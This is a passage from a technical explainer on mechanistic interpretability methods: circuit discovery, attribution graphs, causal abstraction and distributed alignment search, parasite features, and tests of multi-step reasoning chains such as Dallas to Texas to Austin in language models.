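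Faithful behaviour doesn't guarantee the right arrows, either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from the same method. The circuit with the lower KL divergence was the worse match to the reference circuit in 16% of pairs from EAP, 21% from ACDC and 24% from EAP-IG. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), most of the CPR lead that Matryoshka Attribution, a newer method, has on the benchmark comes from circuits that score above 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a relative of EAP-IG selects more consistent sets of arrows but isn't reliably more faithful. According to the paper, this is because these methods calculate scores along a route between two ordinary runs, while patching all the excluded arrows moves the network off that route.

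### From components to features

An arrow between two heads is hard to read as a step in reasoning because each head may do many things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore used SAE features as the nodes of the graph. They estimated the effects of features and arrows on the output with the same gradient approximations as before. They also worked on a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions but relied partly on gender, and repaired it by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to the task.

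The arrows in these graphs are still estimates of what patching would do to the output. Knowing how much one feature directly contributes to another would be more informative, but the nonlinear MLPs between them make this hard to calculate. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) was an early attempt to make the connections between features linear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach into the *attribution graphs* that Anthropic researchers have since used on Claude models.

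### Building an attribution graph

The first step is to replace the MLPs with a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that learns to produce the same outputs from the same inputs by means of sparse features. While an SAE describes an activation, a transcoder imitates a computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

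a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the imitation error plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

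The imitation isn't good enough to use on its own. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, replacing all the MLPs preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the transcoder missed as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values, as Elhage and colleagues did. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and its only nonlinearities are the features' thresholds.

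An arrow from feature s to feature t then has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where w adds up all the linear routes from s to t, through attention heads and the residual stream, that don't pass through another feature. The weights of the arrows into t add up to its input before the threshold, apart from any constant bias. For example, an "Austin" feature might get 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for capitals, and −0.3 from the constants, for a total of 3.2. These constants appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what caused them.

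The effect of removing a feature can differ from its contribution. If the threshold in the example is 1.5, removing Texas lowers the input from 3.2 to 1.2, which turns the Austin feature off. Its activation falls by 3.2, although the arrow's weight is only 2.0.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the weights and scales the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is now the matrix of scaled weights, the influence of each node on every other is

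B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The entries of A² add up the products along all paths with two arrows, A³ does the same for three, and so on. This is Wright's rule, except that the absolute values prevent paths from cancelling. That makes sense for pruning, since two large paths with opposite signs may both belong in an explanation, but it means a node's influence isn't its total effect. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then prune the arrows between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. The graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand into "supernodes", such as all the features for the word "digital".

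### Checking the graph in the original model

The local replacement model matches the original model's output on one prompt but may respond differently to changes, so Ameisen and colleagues intervene in the original model. On "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one route for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. The 8 matches adding 9 to itself (9+9=18), but suppressing the 9 features gave 91, not the 92 that 6+6=12 would suggest. The researchers warn against reading much into these particular numbers.

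In a more systematic test, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rankings by influence in the graph and by actual effect had a correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change to the original and replacement models and compared the results. One layer later, the internal changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This suggests that long chains are less reliable, even if single steps are fairly reliable.

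Some of these tests are easier to pass than they appear. When the attention patterns are frozen, the experiment and the graph both calculate a direct connection between two features from the same fixed weights, so the experiment is almost certain to confirm that connection. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A tests the graph mainly through its indirect effect on C. The researchers usually changed several features at once, often pushed them to negative values, and chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect. They acknowledge that this validation is coarse.

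The number of steps in a chain also depends on the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but the original model may repeat the step. Ameisen and colleagues observed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph can't represent. They think the transcoder may be misdescribing the mechanism here.

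The graphs also omit features that are inactive because something suppressed them, and error nodes can hide almost all of the model's computation. When a request for malware used scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Other groups have since built versions of the method for open models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, describes the resulting graphs as generally sensible, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces.

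### Adding attention to the graph

An attribution graph computed with attention frozen misses the matching step of induction. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a direct arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting up the attention scores, as Elhage and colleagues had done for induction heads, but using features instead of paths. If the query position contains features fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and the key position contains features gⱼ with activations bⱼ, the score is

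Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, so an explanation of attention needs arrows that start from two nodes at once. In the "Sally" example, features for the names of aunts and uncles were important on both sides. When the researchers reduced them on the key side in the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

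We also need to know which heads each arrow passes through. The number of possible sequences of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing arrows only between neighbouring layers, so that no arrow passes through more than one head in sequence. But these arrows cross the original MLPs again, so their effects are no longer linear, and the contributions computed for them may hold only very close to the original prompt. The method also doesn't on its own explain why a head attended to one position rather than another, because that depends on the scores at all the other positions.

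Labelling a head from one graph is also risky. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head known for measuring the width of lines of text and found that it also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years like 1776. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they hadn't noticed from the attention patterns or the feature pairs. An arrow through this head could therefore be correct on one prompt and misleading on another.

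### Fitting a graph to recorded activations

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to learn the arrows from activations alone. They ran GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets. For each question, they averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over all the tokens, then used an SAE to rewrite the average as 13 active features out of 256. They put the 64 most often active features in a table C, with one row per question, and searched for the matrix W that minimises

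‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W), where h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

The first term is the error from predicting each feature as a weighted sum of the others. The second pushes the fit towards fewer arrows. The third is zero only if the arrows form no loops. W∘W squares each weight, so any loop adds a positive number to the diagonal of some power of that matrix. The paper attributes this penalty to DAGMA, but it comes from the older NOTEARS method. The resulting graphs had between 226 and 260 arrows.

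To evaluate a graph, Meherab and colleagues set one feature to zero, recalculated CW, and averaged the change over the features it points to. They did this for 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 random ones. The ratios between the two averaged 5.65, compared with 1.03 for a random baseline. They consider this direct evidence that the graph identifies features with a large causal reach.

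However, the calculation doesn't involve intervening on GPT-2. Setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by exactly cᵢWᵢⱼ, so each "effect" is a fitted coefficient multiplied by an activation. The score doesn't depend on any layer of GPT-2 after layer 12.

Even as a description of the fitted equations, 5.65 is misleading. Many random features have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero. The formula replaces such small effects with 0.001 and caps each ratio at 10, so comparisons with these features usually contribute the full 10. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and the selected features had only 1.3 times the effect of the other half, the score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 5.65. Meherab and colleagues mention the problem and suggest choosing random features that have outgoing arrows, but they also call their score a lower bound because of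 the cap. This seems wrong, since having a larger effect than a feature with no outgoing arrows isn't evidence of anything. The random baseline is also strange, because it is 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three datasets even though each has a different graph.

A more basic problem is that the features can't cause one another. They all come from the same layer in the same run, and information in a transformer only moves to later layers. If two features are correlated, it is usually because earlier layers influenced both. The SAE may create further dependencies because it allows exactly 13 active features, so activating one can keep another inactive.

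The arrows' directions are unreliable too. Suppose A and B are correlated and there are no other features. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, the squared error is smaller when the arrow points to the feature with larger activations, since there is more error to remove. Multiplying A's activations by 100 and dividing its SAE direction by 100 might therefore reverse the arrow, even though this changes nothing about GPT-2 or the SAE's reconstruction.

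There is also little reason to think the data contain multi-step reasoning. In the MIB tests, GPT-2 Small answered only 3% of the questions in one of these datasets correctly, and GPT-2 Medium is not much more capable. For another dataset, LogiQA, Meherab and colleagues report that the prompts had almost no words because the context was in separate fields. GPT-2 may never have read the logic problems, yet the paper interprets the chain-like shape of the LogiQA graph as a sign of sequential deduction.

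A sound test would need features from different layers, with arrows only from earlier to later ones. Researchers would fit the graph on one set of prompts, then use it to predict the effects of changing a feature inside GPT-2 and running the remaining layers on another set. They would compare the size and sign of the predicted and actual changes, including for pairs of features without an arrow, where the graph predicts no direct effect. The baselines should include graphs with shuffled arrows and equally active features, as well as a ranking by correlation. To test a chain A → B → C, they would change A while holding B at its original value. If the graph's only route from A to C goes through B, C should stay the same.

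## Testing a proposed chain against the network

Patching, attribution and statistical fitting all start from a network and produce a graph. One can also start from a proposed graph, such as City → State → Capital, and test whether the network behaves like it. The theory behind this test is *causal abstraction*, which defines when a small causal model is a correct but less detailed description of a large one.

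### When one causal model describes another

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from a function τ that translates every state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. In one of their examples, the detailed model has 99 voters and the simple one has three groups of voters, so τ adds up the votes in each group. For a neural network, τ would take all the activations and return values such as State = Texas. If N is the network, H is the simple model and x is an input to both, the basic requirement is

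τ(N(x, i)) = H(x, ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i on the network, where ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model. We can change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run the simple model, and we should get the same state either way.

Two models with different causal structures can meet this requirement if we can choose the interventions freely. Suppose that X₁ causes X₂ in one model, while the two variables are independent in another. If we only set X₁ in the first model, and always set both variables to the same value in the second, the models always agree. Similarly, an experimenter who always changed State and Capital together, to matching values, could not tell whether State causes Capital.

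Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by using τ to determine which interventions match. Their *strong abstraction* also requires every intervention on the simple model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. *Constructive abstraction*, which they expect to be the most useful version in practice, further requires the detailed variables to be divided into separate groups, one for each variable in the simple model and one for everything the simple model leaves out.

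*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies this theory to neural networks. It shows that we can always turn the network's variables into the simple model's by dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging some of the values of each group. For example, we might ignore most neurons, treat a hundred of the rest as one variable, and count many activations of those hundred as "Texas".

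### Interchange interventions

Setting State to California is easy in the simple model. In the network, nobody knows in advance which numbers mean California, so researchers copy them from a run in which the state is California. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a *base* input b, but gives one part of it the activations h that it has on a *source* input s. This is patching, except that the simple model predicts the result of every swap. For a variable V, the prediction is

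N(b, h ← h(s)) = H(b, V ← V(s))

where N and H now stand for the outputs only. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* defines causal abstraction by requiring this for all pairs of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on which the two outputs match.

A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the swaps can add to an ordinary check of the outputs. It finds the larger of two positive numbers, using three hidden neurons:

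y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₃ = x₁ + x₂

output = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/2

For the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons have values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues describe this network with a simple model that first finds which number is larger and then copies that number. The neurons y₁ and y₂ together represent the comparison.

They present this as a successful abstraction, but it seems to fail the swap test. If the base is (5, 3) and we copy y₁ and y₂ from the source (3, 5), the simple model's comparison becomes "the second number is larger", so it outputs 3. The network's neurons have values 0, 2 and 8, so it still outputs 5. The network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, not which one is larger. It is right on every input, and anyone can read the comparison off its hidden neurons, but it uses a different algorithm from the simple model.

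### Four experiments on the Dallas chain

Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of a network represents State and a later part represents Capital. Three accounts of how the network gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" are:

- *Chain:* the city determines State, State determines Capital, and Capital determines the answer.
- *Memorised pair:* the city determines Capital directly. The network also represents Texas but doesn't use it.
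- *Separate routes:* State affects the answer, but not through the part proposed for Capital, which depends directly on the city.

The base is the Dallas prompt and the source is the same prompt with "Oakland". The accounts predict these answers:

| Experiment on the Dallas prompt | Chain | Memorised pair | Separate routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy State from the Oakland run | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento |
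| 2. Copy Capital from the Oakland run | Sacramento | Sacramento | Either |
| 3. Copy State from the Oakland run, but hold Capital at its Dallas value | Austin | Austin | Sacramento |
| 4. Copy State from the Oakland run, save the resulting Capital, and copy only that into a new Dallas run | Sacramento | Austin | Austin |

Experiment 1 tests whether State matters, but not whether it works through Capital. Experiment 2 tests whether the proposed Capital part affects the answer, but a network with a memorised pair also passes. The link between the variables therefore needs its own tests. Experiment 4, which Geiger and colleagues call a *recursive* interchange intervention, measures the path-specific effect of State through Capital. Only the chain predicts "Sacramento" there. Experiment 3 checks whether State also affects the answer by another route.

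The results of these tests depend on which parts of the network the researcher chooses to represent each variable. If Capital is the entire residual stream at the last token, near the final layer, experiments 3 and 4 will fit the chain whenever experiment 1 does, because every route to the answer passes through that point. If the part chosen for State also contains the identity of the city, experiment 1 will produce "Sacramento" even in a network that memorised the pair. One control is to make the same swap on a question about Dallas's county. If the swap copies only the state, the answer shouldn't change to Alameda County, where Oakland is.

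### Distributed alignment search

Constructive abstraction gives each variable its own neurons, but a network may represent State as a direction that involves many shared ones. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such directions by gradient descent. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions, k, the variable should have.
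2. Rotate the layer's activations with a matrix R, which is random at first.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source. Rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust R to make the simple model's predicted answer more likely, without changing the network's weights. Repeat for many pairs.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

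If k = 1 and R picks out a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h_b + [v · (h_s − h_b)] v

where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. The function that turns activations into these new coordinates, here the rotation R, is called the *alignment map*. Factor analysis can't choose between rotations, but DAS can, because different rotations lead to different swaps and so to different answers. For k > 1 it still learns only a subspace, since the axes within the subspace don't affect the swap.

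Finding the direction by training means the researcher doesn't have to guess where State is. But it makes a high score weaker evidence for the chain, because the procedure searches a huge number of directions for one that produces the desired answers. The training doesn't penalise a direction that the network doesn't normally use.

### The argument for implementation

The argument that a successful test reveals a network's algorithm has four premises:

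1. The simple model predicts an answer for each swap.
2. The alignment map specifies which part of the network to swap for each variable.
3. Under this map, the network gives the predicted answers.
4. If a network and a simple model respond alike to matching interventions, the network implements the model.

The network therefore implements the simple model. Experiments test only premise 3, and only on a sample of swaps, usually with activations taken only from real inputs.

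Premise 4 is attractive because it is hard to say what else implementing an algorithm could involve. If changing each step in the network has exactly the effects it would have in the algorithm, the network seems to have the right causal structure. However, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for implementation. The main objections to premise 4 are cases in which a network passes the test but doesn't seem to implement the algorithm.

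### Directions that are normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found what they call an *interpretability illusion*. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the illusion combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but doesn't distinguish the inputs.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for Dallas and +1 for Oakland, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both cities, but the network would answer "Sacramento" if it rose above 0.5. Swapping either coordinate alone does not change the answer, because later layers ignore the first and the second is the same in both runs. Swapping along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2 does change it. The difference between the runs is (2, 0), so the formula above adds (1, 1) to the Dallas activation,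 which goes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The network then answers "Sacramento", and DAS would have found a State variable that the network does not normally use to answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that an intervention isn't wrong just because it uses directions that later layers ignore. Suppose earlier layers represent Texas as (−1, −1) and California as (1, 1), and later layers use only the second coordinate. The network still represents the state along the diagonal.

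This reply seems right for the case it covers, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the original example, where the second coordinate never changes on ordinary prompts. The two cases differ in whether the coordinate that affects the output also varies with the state in normal runs, which researchers can check without intervening.

### Maps that are too flexible

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require an alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any network matches any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

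- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Since each input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the base and source inputs from their activations, then turn the swapped coordinates into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only produces the answer.

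Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks. One task was the earlier one about Mary and John, for which the proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable that records the order of the names. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. On a small, untrained network for comparing pairs of objects, the most complex maps reached over 80%.

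Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose during training, roughly in line with the model's own performance, and was close to perfect only at the end. The researchers admit that they can't formally justify the intuition that this favors using only linear maps, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. If the network represents State nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it.

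The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from limited data and apply it to new cases. When the researchers trained their nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that had learned where the network represents the order of the names should have worked for the new names too.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that even linear maps can find variables that the network doesn't have. Their thought experiment starts with an ordinary language model that chooses singular or plural verbs correctly, with some direction controlling this choice. They add one neuron that is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

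An alignment map can nevertheless combine the neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Replacing "man" with "woman" in this combined variable can change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural. The researchers call such a variable a *parasite feature*. It joins a *discriminative direction*, which detects something about the input, to a causally unrelated *steering direction*, which changes the output. The model uses this steering direction all the time, so checking for inactive directions may not expose the problem.

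The type of map matters. For a one-dimensional variable, an invertible linear map changes the activation to

h′ = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

so it can read the difference between the inputs along r and write it along a different direction w. A rotation has to use the same direction for both. Suppose the first coordinate is the inert gender neuron and the second controls the verb, with negative values for singular. "Man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1), since both are singular. Here is what happens when the base is "man" and the source is "woman":

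| Map | Change to the activation | Result | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | Borderline |
| Linear, r = (1, 0), w = (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | Plural |
| Rotation, with the gender neuron at ±3 | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | Plural |

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a linear map exists whenever there is a steering direction and the inputs form two clusters that are sufficiently tight and far apart. The directions can be perpendicular and concern unrelated things. For rotations, they need much stronger assumptions about how far apart the clusters are, as in the last row.

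### Gender agreement and two-digit addition

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the activation, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swapped the first coordinate.

One task used the false rule from the thought experiment, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, so no competent model would follow this rule. The researchers trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. In their main model, Pythia-1B, the more flexible map made gender control the verb more strongly than a rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5B, swapping gender at the best layer multiplied the odds of the verb form the rule requires by about 17 with the more flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2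 Medium, both figures were about 12, so rotations may find parasites too.

The other task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues had proposed that models use a variable for whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. No rotation had done this reliably, but the more flexible map did. That success alone didn't show that the researchers had found the carry variable.

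They then trained the same kind of map so that swapping the carry would change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. The maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, even though carrying a one has nothing to do with changing an answer by, say, 3. Removing the two-dimensional subspace from the original experiment lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%.

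The removal test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one. But together with the other maps, it is strong evidence that this variable isn't the one Llama uses to carry. Llama may still have a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps represented nonlinearly.

A defender of premise 4 could reply that the responses to these swaps are real, so the network does implement the odd algorithm in some sense. That is true if "implements" just means "responds alike under some linear map". But then implementation reveals very little about how the network computes its answers on ordinary inputs, which is what a causal chain is supposed to explain. The harder problem is that Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't have a general definition of when two directions are causally unrelated. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry should affect the tens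 digit, so identifying a parasite in that case requires further experiments.

The same thing could happen with Dallas. A network that memorised its answers might have one direction that detects Texan cities and another that favours "Sacramento" over "Austin", and a linear map could join them. The theorem covers only variables with two values, so a test with many states would probably be harder to pass this way.

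### Safeguards

No single check excludes all of these errors:

| Safeguard | What it helps to exclude | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only neurons or rotations | Maps that work as lookup tables | May miss nonlinear variables, and rotations can find parasites |
| Train the same kind of map on a network with random weights | High scores that come from the map alone | Parasites may use directions that exist only in the trained network |
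| Test on new names or words | Maps that memorised their training examples | Parasites can generalise |
| Train the map to produce a nonsensical effect | Accuracy that almost any target could reach | Failure on one nonsensical target doesn't exclude a parasite |
| Remove the subspace | Variables the network doesn't need | Other components may compensate |
| Plot ordinary inputs against the outputs that each region produces | Detection and steering along different directions | Practical only in a few dimensions |

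The limitation of testing on new words is especially important because this test works well against overly flexible maps. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on Llama to make a review's sentiment depend on whether it was about food or entertainment. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, making the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

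Their plots are more informative. The researchers moved an activation to each point in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. In the genuine case, where the subject's number determines the verb, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones. In the parasitic cases, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other, so an ordinary change in the input didn't move the activation towards a different output.

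In the Dallas example, a good nonsensical target would be a shuffled list of state capitals, so that copying California into the State variable should produce "Phoenix" instead of "Sacramento". If a map can learn the shuffled list as well as the real one, its success on the real list is poor evidence that the network looks up capitals by state.

Sun and Toneva propose testing whether two networks use the same algorithm, without an alignment map or a description of the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether the networks' internal representations differ more from each other than from those of their own variants. The score is near 1 if the two networks can't be told apart and near 0 if they can.

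One test of this used hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score between different sorting algorithms was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task about Mary and John, the score between Pythia and GPT-2 models averaged only 0.13, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. Such a comparison can cast doubt on a claim that two networks go from Dallas to Texas to Austin in the same way, even if both have passed the same swap tests. It can't confirm that a network follows that chain.

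## Chains recovered from language models

The chains that researchers have recovered and tested most thoroughly in language models have only two or three steps. Models that reason for longer, in text or in hidden vectors, provide longer chains to study, but tests of the individual arrows in those chains have so far been weaker.

### Early experiments on two-step questions

A language model may correctly state that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but still give the wrong answer when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In 2024, two groups looked inside models to find where this combining of facts happens or fails.

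Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two steps separately. They first checked whether a description like "the singer of 'Superstition'" shifted a model's internal state towards the name Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether strengthening this shift made the model's answer about the singer's mother more like its answer when the question names him. They found strong evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second.

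Biran, Yoran and colleagues found in *Hopping Too Late* that models tend to identify the bridge entity in earlier layers and the final answer in later ones. The failures may therefore occur because the model identifies Stevie Wonder only after passing the layers that could retrieve his mother's name. To test this, the researchers copied a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For many wrong answers, they found a copy that corrected the mistake, although they searched many pairs of layers to find it.

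### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" excite a group that makes the model name some capital. Together, the Texas group and the "say a capital" group make "Austin" a more likely answer. But the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use both the chain and something like the memorised pair.

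The researchers first labelled and grouped the features, then tested the groups in the original model by setting their features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

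They then took the California features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state features help determine the answer. Similar swaps worked for other places, though some places that aren't US states needed stronger activation.

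It is harder to tell how much the shortcut normally contributes. It wasn't strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin" during the swap, but the researchers had pushed the Texas features below zero, which doesn't happen on an ordinary prompt. The Dallas experiment also doesn't separate the two routes, because suppressing Dallas could have weakened the "say Austin" features through either one. One could separate them by suppressing Dallas while holding the Texas features at their original values. Any remaining drop in "say Austin" would have to bypass the Texas features.

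The same paper traces a slightly longer chain in a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features at the end of the first line detect the sound and excite features for words that rhyme with it, such as "rabbit" and "habit". These features later help produce the final word. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers intervened on the line break. The model had apparently chosen a candidate rhyme before writing the second line.

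Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Across all types of prompts, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, and they chose their examples from those successes. Their results show that a model can compute answers through such chains, but not how often it does.

### The same question in neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the Dallas chain in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals and used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's top answers. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They hand-picked 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match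 the ones in Claude, even though the model and the type of variable differ.

The groups are less precise than their names suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other responds to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'". The distinction between the Dallas and Texas groups matters for the chain because a neuron that responds to places all over Texas may already represent the state. If so, the model has done part of the first step before the diagram begins.

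To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states. Because the researchers measured only the final answer, these results are evidence that the groups affect the answer, but not that one group acts through another. The experiments on Claude are better in this respect because they also measured how suppressing one group affected the others.

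One "say a capital" neuron had an especially large effect. According to its description, it responds to "is" in text about state capitals. By multiplying its activation by a number between 0 and 2, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions, for example "Texas" instead of "Austin". They regard this as evidence that the model has a step from states to capitals. The result suggests that the state is available when the model produces its answer, but the neuron might only control what kind of place the model names. If a model had memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair and also represented Texas, turning off such a neuron could well have the same effect.

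Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, so one neuron rarely has such control. But the neurons on those paths mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

### Scar and Simba

Cammarata's essay on neurons describes a similar experiment on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The model correctly answers "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. The bridge entity is Simba, the main character, whose father is killed by Scar. Researchers at Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 "Lion King" neurons. When they removed these neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. When they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, it was 91%.

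Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a genuine causal experiment but asks how many of the 18 neurons were necessary and whether other neurons could have had the same effect. According to Yavuz, the essay doesn't report how the researchers chose the size of the group, what they replaced the activations with, or what smaller subsets do. The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for his hardware, so he ran two studies on smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, and he tested them all.

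### A group that looked causal

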